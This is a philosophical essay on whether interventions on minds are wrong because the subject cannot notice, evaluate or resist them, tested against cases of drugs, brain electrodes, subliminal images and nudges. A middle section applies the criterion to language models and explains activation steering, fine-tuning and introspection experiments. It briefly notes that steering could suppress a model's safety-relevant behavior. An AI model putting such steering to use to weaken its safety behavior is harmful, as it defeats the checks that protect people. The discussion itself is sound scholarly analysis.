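# Awareness and resistibility as the test of wrongful interventions on minds

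## What the proposal says, and the interventions it is about

Under the awareness-and-resistibility criterion, a proposal in the ethics of influence, an intervention on a mind is objectionable when, and because, the subject cannot notice, evaluate or resist it. Its parts come mostly from philosophers and lawyers who ask what protection people should have against mind-altering drugs, brain stimulation and manipulative technology. A simpler rival view is that interventions are wrong because they act directly on the brain. The criterion is also relevant to language models, since engineers can change a model's behavior by editing its internal state while it runs, without leaving any sign of the edit in the text the model reads.

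### One change of attitude, four routes

Suppose Ana is wary of Tom, a new colleague, in the morning and trusts him by the evening, as her friend Ruth wanted. Ruth might have persuaded her by telling her, truthfully, that Tom once took the blame for a mistake that wasn't his. She might have hidden an image of Tom's face next to something Ana loves in a video Ana was watching, and shown it too briefly for Ana to see it consciously. She might have slipped a drug into Ana's coffee that makes people more trusting for a day. Or she might have switched on an electrode that Ana already has in her brain for medical reasons, so that the current removed the wariness.

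This discussion assumes that all four work, which probably overstates the power of the hidden image. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls the popular picture of subliminal advertising almost certainly a wild exaggeration. The cases are standard. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, repeat three examples from the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel: an online store that uses subliminal imagery, a restaurant that spikes drinks with an appetite enhancer, and someone who covertly modulates brain activity through an implanted electrode. Douglas and Forsberg contrast these with persuasive argument, which may change a mind a great deal but, they think, probably infringes no right.

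Most people will share that reaction, but explaining it is harder. In *The Right to Mental Autonomy*, Ratoff (2024) asks what makes rational argument permissible and pharmacological manipulation impermissible. Several obvious answers fail when applied to the four versions of Ana's day.

The size of the change can't be the answer, because it is the same in all four cases. Size may well matter when it varies. In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"*, a short note on his own book, Douglas (2026) suggests that the wrongness of an interference may depend on how important the altered mental states are. Lack of consent alone can't be the answer either, since Ana agreed to none of the four interventions, including the argument. In *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, Douglas (2024) points out that a person who compliments a stranger's outfit, or tells him to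 look at the sunset, changes the stranger's mental states without asking and does him no wrong.

Harm doesn't explain why these interventions are wrong either. Tom may be trustworthy, in which case Ana is better off. In a similar case from Douglas and Forsberg, a well-meaning barista secretly puts a mild antidepressant in a gloomy customer's coffee, and his mood lifts for a few hours. They still judge that she wrongs him. Whether the resulting belief is true doesn't explain the wrong, either. In another of Douglas's examples, one person comes to believe that it will rain because someone stimulates the relevant neural circuits, and another because someone truthfully reports the forecast. Both end up with the same belief, but only the stimulation looks like interference.

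The remaining possible test is the route into the mind, but it seems to misclassify the hidden image. The drug and the electrode are direct interventions, meaning that they change the mind by a route other than the senses. The image enters through Ana's eyes like any other picture, so a test based on the route would group it with the argument. Whether the route matters in some other way is a separate debate. With the image, the drug and the electrode alike, Ana doesn't know that anything is working on her, so she has no occasion to ask whether she should let it.

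### The three conditions

The criterion is a three-part test based on that observation. Noticing an influence means being aware of it or being able to become aware of it easily. This definition comes from a well-known account of manipulation by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their description of a hidden influence as one that people aren't conscious of and "couldn't easily become aware of".

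To evaluate an influence is to judge, by one's own standards, whether to accept it or its result. Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues (2023) emphasize evaluation most in *The Mystery of Mental Integrity*. They argue that some neurotechnologies pose a threat because they bypass a person's reasoning, but only if this bypassing also reliably leaves people alienated from their own mental states.

To resist an influence is to keep it from determining what one thinks or does. Lawyers long ago distinguished whether a person can resist an intervention from whether it is physically intrusive. In a 1970s comment on *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health*, an American case about experimental psychosurgery, Jay Alexander Gold listed "it requires a physical intrusion into the brain" and "it is impossible for a subject to resist" as separate features that made such surgery so drastic.

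A person can have some of the three abilities (noticing, evaluating and resisting an intervention) without the others. A patient may know that her stimulator is on and judge the calm it produces to be unwelcome, yet be unable to resist it. Another patient may know that a technician has just changed the settings, but be less able to evaluate the new settings because they dull her judgment. Someone with fixed opinions may resist the influence of a hidden image without ever learning that there was one. More often, though, the failures occur together, because it is hard to assess or deliberately oppose something one is unaware of.

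The criterion, as stated, does not specify when the subject must have these abilities. In Douglas's main case, you attach electrodes to the head of your sleeping housemate, Lucien, and lift his gloom for a week. In one variant, Lucien knew about the plan beforehand and could have stopped it by locking his bedroom door, but never got around to it. Douglas thinks the stimulation is just as wrong as in the main case. If having the abilities beforehand were enough, the criterion would not count it as wrong, because Lucien knew about the plan, could think it over, and could easily have prevented it. So a defender of the criterion should ask about the subject's abilities while the influence is operating, when Lucien is asleep and has none of the three.

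That fix creates a smaller problem, since a patient under anaesthetic has none of them either. The natural solution is to exempt influences that the subject agreed to in advance. Douglas allows for this in his own theory. His example is a patient who, while competent, consents to a calming injection in case he later becomes delirious.

### Three readings

The words "cannot notice, evaluate or resist" are ambiguous, and the ambiguity changes the verdicts.

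On the first reading, failure of any one condition is enough to make an intervention wrongful. European law describes manipulative techniques in roughly the same way. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, from the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, covers techniques that people are not consciously aware of, and also those where people are aware but "can still be deceived or are not able to control or resist them". Being deceived is close to, though not the same as, being unable to evaluate, and the recital joins the failures with "or". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that such a failure is not sufficient for a ban, because the technique must also materially distort someone's behavior and be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

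On the second reading, an intervention is objectionable only if the subject can do none of the three. This is the more natural reading of the English, since someone who "cannot sing, dance or act" can do none of them.

The third reading replaces the yes-or-no test with a scale. The less of each ability the subject has, the more objectionable the intervention is. Ligthart (2025) defends a similar legal view in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*. Ligthart argues that if the right to mental integrity protects people's autonomy over their own minds, then an intervention that leaves them less mental control infringes the right more severely and needs a stronger justification. Ligthart also reports that people are usually assumed to have most control over what they consciously perceive, less over subliminal stimuli, and least, if any, over drugs and brain stimulation.

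To sort Ana's cases, we need to assume some more details about them. The hidden image has only a slight effect, so if Ana asked herself why she had warmed to Tom, she could set the feeling aside. The drug makes her feel odd and lets her wonder about her mood, but she can't stop trusting Tom until the drug wears off. The electrode leaves no trace she could feel, and whenever she examines her trust in Tom, the current makes it seem well founded.

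| Case | Notice | Evaluate | Resist | Any one failure | All three failures | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Yes | Yes | Yes | Acceptable | Acceptable | Least objectionable |
| Hidden image | No | The result only | Yes, on reflection | Objectionable | Acceptable | In between |
| Drug in coffee | The effect, not the cause | The result, partly | No | Objectionable | Acceptable | In between |
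| Electrode | No | No | No | Objectionable | Objectionable | Most objectionable |

The first reading matches the common reaction best, but it threatens to condemn far too much. Douglas mentions a person who wears perfume on a date and so stirs feelings of attraction. The date may never notice the perfume's effect, and hardly anyone would call this a wrong. The second reading avoids that result but has a serious drawback, because it does not condemn Ruth for drugging Ana's coffee if Ana could tell she felt odd. Someone who holds it would need a separate objection to the drug, such as the lack of consent or the physical trespass.

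The third reading ranks the argument best and the electrode worst, but it doesn't settle the order of the image and the drug, because Ana is better able to resist the image and more likely to notice the drug. Without a rule for weighing the two abilities against each other, the ranking is only partial. Ligthart's account doesn't have this problem because it treats control as a single quantity. The third reading also allows comparisons without setting a threshold for how little ability is too little, so the threshold needs a separate argument.

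These verdicts apply to the cases as described, not to images, drugs or electrodes in general. If the drug were strong enough to leave Ana unable to tell that anything had changed, or to question it, it would move into the electrode's row. The criterion therefore differs from any test based on the route by which an intervention reaches the mind, so applying it to language models takes more than finding the nearest human analogy.

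### Prompts, steering and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a vector, a list of numbers that may be thousands of entries long. The vectors pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token, drawing on the tokens before it, and adds the update to that token's vector. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to score every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

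What the layers compute depends on the model's weights, typically billions of numbers fixed during training. Activations are temporary and depend on the text, while the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. So if Ruth wanted to make a model, rather than Ana, more trusting, she could change the text, the activations or the weights.

A prompt is an indirect intervention because it acts through text the model reads. If Ruth writes "give people the benefit of the doubt" at the top of the conversation, the sentence changes the activations through the model's ordinary processing. It also remains in the context, where the model can draw on it when producing later tokens.

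Activation steering leaves the text alone and changes the activations themselves. In its basic form the operation is

h' = h + αv

Here h is the model's activation vector at a chosen layer and token position. The steering vector v is a list of numbers of the same length that represents a direction such as "more trusting", and the number α sets the strength. The result, h', replaces h, and the model continues its computation from there. For example, with three-entry vectors, if h = (2, −1, 0.5), v = (0, 1, 0.5) and α = 2, then h' = (2, 1, 1.5). A negative α reverses the direction, so the same vector can strengthen or suppress a behavior. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes this as bidirectional control.

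Researchers usually find v by comparing a model's activations on different prompts. To make the "all caps" vector in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the experimenters recorded a model's activations on a prompt containing text in capitals and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) credits Turner and colleagues (2023) with using the difference in activations between opposing prompts, and Rimsky and colleagues (2024) with averaging such differences over many examples to get a more stable direction.

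The evidence so far suggests that steering a model does not always put it in the state that a prompt would have produced. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, tried to move open-weight models toward either Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, or utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Prompting for one framework raised the model's score on that framework and lowered its score on the other, but steering vectors for either one moved both scores in the same direction.

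Steering and prompting can also differ in scale. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering vectors with the natural changes in activations between tasks. In the two settings they studied, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change, and steering at the natural size did little. So a steered model may be in a state that no ordinary text would produce. In Ana's story, the change of attitude was stipulated to be the same in all four versions. Anyone comparing a prompt with a steering vector has to check whether the two changes match, because otherwise a difference in how objectionable they seem may come from what changed rather than from awareness or resistance.

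In fine-tuning, engineers run the model on further examples, measure how far its outputs are from the ones they want, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the difference, repeating this many times. The change persists in every later conversation, whereas steering ends when the engineer stops adding the vector, and a prompt affects only the conversations that contain it. A fine-tuned model also has no unmodified version of itself running alongside for comparison.

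Under the criterion, whether steering or prompting a model is acceptable depends on whether the model can detect and resist it, even though steering resembles an electrode in the brain and a prompt resembles speech. Steering would pass if the model could reliably notice the steering vector, assess it and counteract it. A prompt would fail if it affected the model in ways the model could not detect or resist, even if the prompt's text was in plain view. Experiments are needed to establish whether models can detect and resist either kind of intervention.

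People disagree about whether language models have experiences, preferences or anything else that would give them morally relevant interests. If they have none, steering a model cannot wrong it, though it could still harm people, for instance by suppressing the model's safety-relevant behavior, a risk that *AmbiSteer* (2026) raises. Every claim that covert steering wrongs a model is therefore conditional on the model having such interests. Researchers can study the three abilities without settling this question. For example, *Emergent Introspective Awareness* counted a model as noticing an injected concept if it reported the concept before its own output could have revealed it. Some models sometimes did this, but that leaves open whether they experienced anything when they did.

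## Why acting on the brain might not be what is wrong

Asked what was wrong with the drug in Ana's coffee, many people would answer that Ruth tampered with her brain. But Ruth would have changed Ana's brain by talking to her, too. Philosophers who deny that acting on the brain is itself the wrong start from this fact. In steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anything that changes a mind also changes a brain.
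2. Some things that change a mind, such as a truthful argument, wrong nobody.
3. So changing someone's brain is not enough to wrong them.
4. If drugs and electrodes are usually more objectionable than arguments, some other difference must explain why.
5. The route an influence takes matters morally only because of something that usually goes with it.
6. So the wrong lies in whatever goes with the route. A direct intervention that lacks this feature escapes the objection, and an indirect one that has it does not.

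Step 1 is hard to dispute without treating mind and brain as separable substances. Christoph Bublitz defends it in a comment on *Moral Enhancement* by the ethicists Focquaert and Schermer (2015), which includes both the comment and their reply. They had written that direct interventions change thought by targeting the brain, while indirect ones change the brain by targeting thought. Bublitz objects that the first effect of any intervention, including talk therapy, is a physical process in the brain. Focquaert and Schermer agree and say they never meant to defend dualism.

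Most of the disagreement is about step 5. "Acting on the brain" can mean changing the brain, or it can mean changing it by a route other than the senses. The first three steps address only the first meaning. Someone can accept that conversation alters neurons and still hold that people have a claim against anyone who alters their neurons without going through their senses.

The word "direct" gives that view less support than it seems to. Bublitz imagines one person who watches psychedelic patterns on a screen and another who swallows a pill that produces the same visions. Light from the screen sets off brain processes as soon as it hits the retina, whereas the body has to digest the pill, metabolize it and carry it across the blood-brain barrier. The screen therefore looks more direct than the pill if we count causal steps. Bublitz instead defines indirect interventions as stimuli that people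 perceive through their outward senses. This definition makes the distinction usable but doesn't give a reason to care about it.

### Levy's parity principle

The philosopher Neil Levy is the best-known opponent of the view that the route an intervention takes to the mind matters in itself. His *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis* concludes that interventions in the brain are not especially problematic just because they are internal. The extended mind thesis is the claim that mental states can extend beyond the skull, so that a notebook someone relies on to remember things may literally be part of that person's mind.

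Heinrichs (2017), in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, quotes two versions of the ethical parity principle from Levy's book on neuroethics. The strong version holds that, because the mind extends into the environment, altering the external props people think with is, other things being equal, ethically on a par with altering their brains. The weak version doesn't rely on this extended mind claim. It holds that altering external props is ethically on a par with altering the brain exactly to the extent that our reasons for objecting to altering the brain also apply to altering the props.

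Heinrichs argues that the strong version needs an unstated premise, that altering any one thing that contributes to a mind's workings is ethically on a par with altering any other. This premise is doubtful, because covering the paper on which someone is doing sums doesn't seem as bad as using magnetic stimulation to disable the part of their brain that does them. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) also rejects the strong version, and substantially modifies the weak one. The awareness-and-resistibility criterion doesn't need the extended mind, so these objections to the strong version do little to weaken it.

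The weak version is much harder to deny, but less follows from it. If the reason for objecting to the drug is that Ana can't detect or resist it, that reason also applies to any image she can't detect or resist. If the reason is instead that the drug bypasses her senses, it doesn't apply to the image, and the weak principle is still true. In effect, the principle requires critics of neurotechnology to state their reason and apply it consistently, but it doesn't establish which reason is right.

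In the summary of a talk in Oxford, Levy makes the bolder claim that the means of intervening in a mind is irrelevant to the intervention's moral status, and that what matters is how it affects the agent. But Ana's resulting trust is the same in all four cases by assumption, so "how it affects the agent" needs to include more than her final attitude. Otherwise the principle would treat Ruth's truthful argument and the electrode as morally equivalent. The natural addition is the effect on Ana's control over her own mind, and control is also what Levy and his main critics argue about.

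### Bublitz on control

Those critics are Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, whose 2014 article Douglas and Forsberg quote at length. Bublitz and Merkel argue for a right to mental self-determination, which they think direct interventions threaten more than indirect ones do. Bublitz develops the case in a later chapter, *Why Means Matter*, arguing that the basic difference between interventions is their causal pathway. On this view, people have different kinds and amounts of control over what reaches their minds by different pathways, and nonperceptual pathways regularly bypass their control and resistance.

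In the comment on Focquaert and Schermer, Bublitz gives reasons for the ranking that Ligthart reports, which puts drugs and brain stimulation at the bottom. Nobody can consciously control electric currents, magnetic fields or chemical changes in their head. Bublitz suggests that the mind as a whole has more control over sights and sounds, even when people process them unconsciously, because it evolved to handle such stimuli. Bublitz allows for exceptions, and adds that nobody fully controls their reaction even to a stimulus they are conscious of, such as a heartbreaking story about refugees.

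On this account, control is what matters morally, and the route an intervention takes matters only as evidence about control. Bublitz more or less says this. If a patient sets the parameters of her own deep brain stimulator, the device doesn't undermine her autonomy, even though it acts on her brain directly through an electrode and its effects set in by themselves. It becomes a problem when somebody else controls it without her consent. So *Why Means Matter* supports step 5 of the argument, even though its purpose is to show that means matter.

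The law could still sensibly draw a line based on the route an intervention takes. Age limits on buying alcohol use age as a rough stand-in for maturity, even though being seventeen is not itself the problem. Bublitz proposes a similar rule, under which the law would prohibit nonconsensual direct interventions, with few exceptions, and presume that indirect ones are permissible, especially when they are exercises of free speech. Bublitz calls this a normative dualism rather than an ontological one.

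Levy rejects the distinction between direct and indirect interventions even as a rule of thumb. He argues that influences that work through psychological processing can destroy control just as much, that some direct interventions are harmless, and that for the foreseeable future indirect interventions will threaten autonomy far more often and more deeply. But their frequency is weaker evidence against the rule than it seems. People encounter far more advertisements than brain electrodes, so advertisements could do most of the damage even if any single electrode were much more likely to bypass control. A rule of thumb should be judged by the risk per intervention, and Bublitz may well be right about that risk.

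Bublitz also argues that direct interventions misappropriate mechanisms of the brain, and this second ground doesn't obviously reduce to control. If such misappropriation is a wrong, it could be one even when the person is fully aware of the intervention and could easily resist it, just as someone can use my things improperly while I watch and could stop them. But the objection depends on what counts as proper use. If proper use means the function for which a mechanism evolved, then many advertisements misappropriate it as well, and so does a medicine that the patient chose. If it means use that the owner permits, then the wrong lies in the lack of consent, and an unwanted electrode is wrong for the same reason as unwanted hypnosis. It isn't clear that there is a third meaning under which only interventions that bypass perception would be improper.

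### Trespass on the body

A defender of the brain-route view might appeal to people's right to keep others out of their bodies, since drugs and electrodes enter the body and arguments don't. Douglas and Forsberg test this by varying their case of the barista who secretly gives a gloomy customer a mild antidepressant. In the variant, the customer looks wheezy, and the barista secretly gives him a mild asthma medicine that lets him breathe more easily for a few hours. The two drugs enter his body in the same way and to about the same degree. Yet Douglas and Forsberg judge that giving the antidepressant is more seriously wrong, or wrong in a different way, and they suggest that a separate duty not to interfere with minds would explain the difference.

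The pair is also awkward for the criterion. The customer knows nothing about either drug and can resist neither, so his ignorance and helplessness can't be what makes the antidepressant worse. Anyone who holds the criterion has to assume that minds have a special claim to protection. The three conditions specify when someone violates that claim, but they don't explain why it exists.

Other cases involve no bodily intrusion. Your housemate, a budding neuroscientist, creeps in at night and holds magnets just above your scalp, never touching you, which dulls the pain in a leg sore from a half-marathon. Hypnosis against someone's will works entirely through the senses, as does aversion therapy in which authority figures show a person distressing images whenever he does something they disapprove of. Douglas and Forsberg think the housemate acts wrongly and that these forms of brainwashing are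 typically wrong. If so, mental interference can be wrong without touching the body or acting directly on the brain.

### The spray and the green walls

The discussion so far favors the view that interference with the mind is what counts, and that control, or awareness and resistibility, might determine which interference is objectionable. Douglas's 2018 chapter, *Neural and Environmental Modulation of Motivation*, challenges that view by comparing three things a prison superintendent might do.

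In Calming Spray, she responds to a series of attacks among prisoners by spraying the corridors with a drug that dampens extreme aggressive impulses. She announces the spray beforehand, and the prisoners can see it. In Antiviral Spray, she announces and releases a similar spray that makes infected prisoners less contagious and has no mental effects. In Calming Walls, she announces that she will paint the corridors a soothing green, and seeing the green reduces aggression through a brute subconscious process. None of the measures is thought to carry health risks, and all three prevent about the same amount of harm.

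Douglas expects most people to find Calming Spray more objectionable than Antiviral Spray, so bodily intrusion can't fully explain what is wrong with Calming Spray. Douglas also finds Calming Walls innocuous, and addresses the argument to readers who agree. The argument therefore needs a feature of the mental interference that makes Calming Spray worse than Calming Walls.

Douglas credits Merkel with the suggestion that the superintendent is entitled to paint the walls but not to adjust the prisoners' brain chemistry. Douglas asks why she isn't entitled to do both. If the reason is that the prisoners own their bodies, the objection is about bodies and doesn't explain why the mental interference is wrong. If the reason is the way the spray changes their minds, then changing minds that way would be wrong whoever did it, and appealing to the limits of the superintendent's authority adds nothing.

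Another suggestion is that the spray is wrong because it changes motives without engaging reason, whereas classes in which prisoners read literature chosen to inspire empathy with victims would engage it. But the paint doesn't engage reason either, since a green wall gives nobody a reason to be calm. People also use such methods on themselves without doing anything wrong. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* repeats Douglas's example of someone who has trouble feeling sympathy for the global poor and sets up the television to stir it.

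Douglas then considers awareness. The prisoners have heard about both measures and can see both the spray and the paint. In Calming Walls they can also observe the first step of the process, seeing green, but none of the later steps. Douglas concludes that the paint is barely easier to monitor than the spray.

Resistibility fares no better. A prisoner could try to resist the paint in three places:

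- He could avoid looking at it, which would mean walking around with his eyes closed. Avoiding the spray would take something comparable, such as wearing a gas mask all day.
- He could look at the wall and refuse to believe that it is green, but people don't have that sort of control over perceptual beliefs.
- He could try to stop the perception from calming him. He can't do this directly, though he might work himself into a rage, and that might counteract the spray as well.

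Where the costs of resistance might differ, Douglas stipulates that they are equal, and reports that the spray still seems worse.

That leaves three options, all uncomfortable, and Douglas doesn't choose among them. The spray's mental effects may be no more troubling than the paint's, and the objection to the spray may be mostly about the body, but then the spray should be hardly worse than the antiviral. The paint may be as troubling as the spray, in which case many ordinary changes to people's surroundings are suspect too. Or there may be a moral difference between the two that nobody can satisfactorily explain.

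Awareness and resistibility can't solve the puzzle as Douglas sets it up, because the two cases match on both, so a defender of the criterion has to judge them alike. If failing one condition is enough to make an intervention objectionable, both are objectionable, because the prisoners can't easily resist in either case. If all three conditions must fail, both are acceptable, because the prisoners know what is going on.

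The defender can still question the intuition. Airborne drugs would usually be invisible and very hard to avoid, and people who read that this one is no harder to notice or resist than a coat of paint may react as if it were the usual kind. This explanation is speculative, and supporting it would take experiments with varied versions of the cases.

Another reply helps the rival view more. Douglas's first option assumes that the bodily wrong and the mental wrong simply add up, and they may not. Breaking into someone's house to read her diary seems worse than breaking in and, separately, peeking at a diary she left on a park bench. Similarly, entering a body to change a mind might be worse than the two acts taken separately. That would explain why Calming Spray is worse than both other measures. It would also mean that the physical route has some moral weight of its own, at least when it passes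 through the body, which step 5 denies.

### Nudges and neurochemicals

A nudge is a change in how options are presented, meant to shift choices without removing options or changing incentives much. Ivanković (2023), in *What (if anything) morally separates environmental from neurochemical behavioral interventions?*, pairs nudges and similar influences with chemical counterparts:

| Setting | Environmental influence | Neurochemical influence |
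|---|---|---|
| Diner | Walls in a hunger-inducing red | Free drinks with a little ghrelin, which increases appetite |
| Cafeteria | Fruit and vegetables at eye level | A spray that creates a mild desire for their flavors |
| Examination room | A doctor's white coat, worn to encourage trust | Oxytocin in the air, for the same purpose |
| City | More parks, to reduce violence and suicide | Small amounts of lithium in the water supply |

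Ivanković assumes that both members of each pair have equally strong effects and no side effects, and initially that the people affected are unaware of them. The "Similarity Thesis" is that any moral conclusion about one member also applies to the other. Under Levy's parity principle, as Ivanković reads it, only costs and benefits matter. Under the Similarity Thesis, the nature of an intervention matters too, but the two members are morally alike in nature. Ivanković cautiously rejects the thesis on three grounds.

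Ivanković thinks that physical invasiveness, the most obvious objection to acting on the brain, has limited force. The mental effect seems to matter more, as Douglas argued. It is also unclear which physical contact counts as invasive, because light and sound act on the body too. A vanilla scent that makes patients more trusting enters their lungs much as oxytocin does, but inhaling it hardly seems to add to whatever is wrong with using it covertly.

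The ground closest to the criterion is whether people can avoid an influence once it is disclosed. A nudge usually works by triggering a mental shortcut, and someone who knows about the nudge may be able to prevent that. Ivanković imagines a university that announces that it uses health-promoting techniques and leaves out booklets with the details. Students who read why the salad is at eye level can choose as if it weren't, but those who read about the spray still have to hold their breath or resist the desire once they have it. In society at large, attentive people can spot a nudge and complain about it publicly, whereas nobody can see lithium in tap water.

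Ivanković acknowledges that the evidence for this is mixed. Asking people to give reasons for their choices can weaken some framing effects, but red walls and parks affect people day after day and are harder to avoid. In one study of advance directives, people who learned that a default was affecting their choice still went along with it, though they may have agreed with it once they knew. So the difference is whether knowing about an influence stops it from working. Many nudges stop working and most drugs don't, but this distinction doesn't match the one between influences that act through the senses and those that act by other routes.

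The remaining ground is inevitability, since a cafeteria has to put its food somewhere and every arrangement will favor some dishes. In *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, Douglas (2022) uses the same cafeteria spray to argue that if this excuse works for nudges, it also works for drugs. The students' brains are already in some chemical state that affects what they want for lunch, and the spray merely replaces one chemical influence with another. Ivanković answers that arranging food is part of running a cafeteria, while dosing the air is not. Where a chemical influence is part of an unavoidable decision, the objection seems to disappear. For example, someone has to choose a building's ventilation system, and the choice affects oxygen levels and so how well people inside can concentrate.

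The ventilation example counts against the criterion in its broadest form. Most people in the building would never notice the effect on their concentration and could do little about it, yet installing the system seems fine. If inevitability excuses it, the criterion needs an exception that has nothing to do with the subject's abilities.

Ivanković thinks that none of the three grounds is enough alone, but that together they make a real moral difference, which is clearest in the cafeteria and the examination room and weaker in the diner and the city. Ivanković admits that this view has a problem, because the feeling that drugs are worse is immediate and strong, and it probably doesn't come from three intricate considerations at once.

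### If the customer knows, or has an antidote

The barista's antidepressant is a clearer test case than the prison because its details are easier to vary. Suppose she tells the customer about the drug before he drinks. He can then refuse the drink. If he drinks it anyway, he has in effect agreed to take the drug, and it is hard to see what would still be wrong with giving it to him.

Suppose instead she tells him after he has emptied the cup. He now knows what is happening and can form an opinion about it, but his mood will stay lifted for hours whatever he thinks. Most of the wrong seems to remain. Knowing might even make things worse, as in a case Ivanković takes from Coons and Weber, where someone learns he is about to be forcibly injected with a love potion and then has to watch himself succumb.

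Now suppose the barista tells the customer about the drug and also hands him a mint that cancels it at once, with no side effects. He can notice the influence, evaluate it and easily resist it, so the criterion gives no reason to object to the mental interference. She still seems to have done something wrong, because she put a drug in his body without asking and left him to undo it. But both complaints would apply equally to the asthma medicine if it came with its own mint. If the antidepressant is no worse than the asthma medicine when he knows about each and can cancel either, then awareness and resistibility account for the extra wrong of interfering with his mind. Otherwise, something else contributes to it.

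Douglas's prison example doesn't settle this question. The prisoners know about Calming Spray, but they can escape it only by taking extreme measures. Douglas makes the spray and the paint equally hard to resist, and never considers a spray that a prisoner could easily resist.

The extra wrong does seem to shrink a great deal when the mint is available, but whether it vanishes may depend on the drug. Focquaert and Schermer worry that direct interventions are more likely to compromise a person's reflection on the changes they produce. An antidepressant could do this by leaving the customer so content that he can't be bothered to take the mint, since he would then be judging the drug in a mood that the drug gave him. The criterion can handle that case because his evaluation is impaired, but it gives no grounds for objecting to a drug that leaves his judgment intact. In this it differs from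 Bublitz's charge of misappropriation and from Douglas's later view, in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'*, that the wrong lies in significant changes made through processes insensitive to reasons.

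## What it means to be aware of an influence

The barista could tell her gloomy customer that his coffee has a certain powder in it, that the powder will lift his mood for a few hours, or that she added it to cheer him up. He could learn any one of these facts without learning the others. So before asking whether someone can notice an influence, it helps to list what he could notice about it.

In *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, De Marco and Douglas (2023) distinguish three kinds of fact about a nudge. In one of their examples, cafeteria staff put healthy food at eye level and unhealthy food lower down, so that diners pick more of the healthy food.

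- The environmental fact is about the feature of the surroundings that the staff are using: the healthy food is at eye level.
- The effect fact is about what that feature does to people: the placement might influence what a diner chooses.
- The nudger fact is about somebody's action and intention: someone put the food there, knowing that this might influence diners, in order to get them to choose it.

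A diner in the queue can hardly miss that the salad is right in front of him, but seeing the arrangement isn't the same as being aware of its influence. He could describe the whole counter accurately and still believe that he took the salad simply because he felt like salad.

To know the effect fact, he has to know that people tend to take what is at eye level, which he can't learn by looking at the counter, and he has to apply this to himself. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, repeats an old example of the effect such knowledge can have. People buying a new car often add an expensive radio that they would never buy at that price a day later. Once someone points this out, they typically try to correct for it. Some refuse the radio, while others decide that it would have been worth buying the next day too.

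The nudger fact, whether anybody is behind the influence, is harder to find out. A diner who understands eye-level placement may still not know whether the staff put the bowl there to influence her or just had nowhere else to put it. De Marco and Douglas make the same point about nudges in general: someone may know that a feature affects her without being able to tell whether anybody is behind it.

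Noticing an influence matters to the criterion largely because it gives a person an occasion to evaluate and oppose that influence. The effect fact is therefore the central one. A diner who knows it can ask himself whether he would still want the salad if it were on the bottom shelf, even if the arrangement is an accident. The nudger fact matters mostly for evaluation. The diner may be glad of help from a dietician but annoyed to learn that the kitchen pushes salad because it makes the most money on it. So someone who knows only the environmental and effect facts has noticed an influence, but he may lack some of what he needs to judge it.

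Ana doesn't even know the environmental fact about the hidden image. Feeling odd after the drug doesn't give her the effect fact either, because an effect fact links a change to its cause.

### Four kinds of transparency

Defenders of nudges often say that nudges are acceptable if they are transparent. De Marco and Douglas find that writers use "transparent" in four different senses. Here is what each sense means in the cafeteria.

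| Kind of transparency | What it takes | Does it enable the diner to notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical disclosure | The staff would be able or willing to defend the arrangement publicly | No |
| Actual disclosure | The staff tell people the relevant facts | Only if they tell the diner |
| Hypothetical awareness | The diner could easily become aware of the facts | Yes, by definition |
| Actual awareness | The diner is aware of the facts | Yes, he already has |

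Hypothetical disclosure comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudging. They borrow a principle from the philosopher John Rawls that bars a government from choosing policies it couldn't or wouldn't defend to its own citizens. This may keep officials honest, but a manager can be willing to explain the counter's arrangement without ever telling anyone about it. Actual disclosure to the wrong people has the same defect. Explaining the arrangement to the school board doesn't make the students in the queue any better able to notice it.

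The criterion requires only hypothetical awareness, so a person counts as noticing an influence if he could easily become aware of it. Requiring actual awareness would be too demanding, since hardly anyone thinks about the layout of a counter while choosing lunch. A diner who could work out the layout's influence in a moment if he cared to has the ability the criterion requires. Disclosure is one way to give him that ability, but he may not need it. De Marco and Douglas imagine Sunstein himself walking into the cafeteria, where he would know without being told why the salad was at eye level.

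De Marco and Douglas suspect that many people, unlike Sunstein, don't know about defaults, framing or food placement, and so can't easily become aware of the effect and nudger facts. If they are right, many ordinary nudges fail the noticing condition. They don't conclude that these nudges are hard to resist, because they argue that resistance doesn't require awareness. But if the criterion is read so that failing either condition is enough, these nudges would be objectionable even if they were easy to resist.

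### How watchful a person has to be

Whether something is easy to notice depends on how hard one is looking and on what one already knows. Bovens approaches this by asking why Thaler and Sunstein accept the cafeteria but reject subliminal images. If a government spliced subliminal pictures of people happily eating carrots into a television programme to get viewers to eat better, announcing the policy in general terms wouldn't help anyone spot a particular picture. By contrast, a diner at the cafeteria can see here and now how the food is arranged.

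Bovens concludes that any watchful person should in principle be able to unmask each instance of a nudge. They should be able to identify the intention behind the arrangement and blow the whistle if the government has overstepped. A sign next to the salad isn't required and might spoil the effect, since these techniques "typically work better in the dark". The ability to unmask nudges protects people who voted against being nudged. It also prevents a government that has permission to promote carrots from using nudges to quietly improve its own image before the next election.

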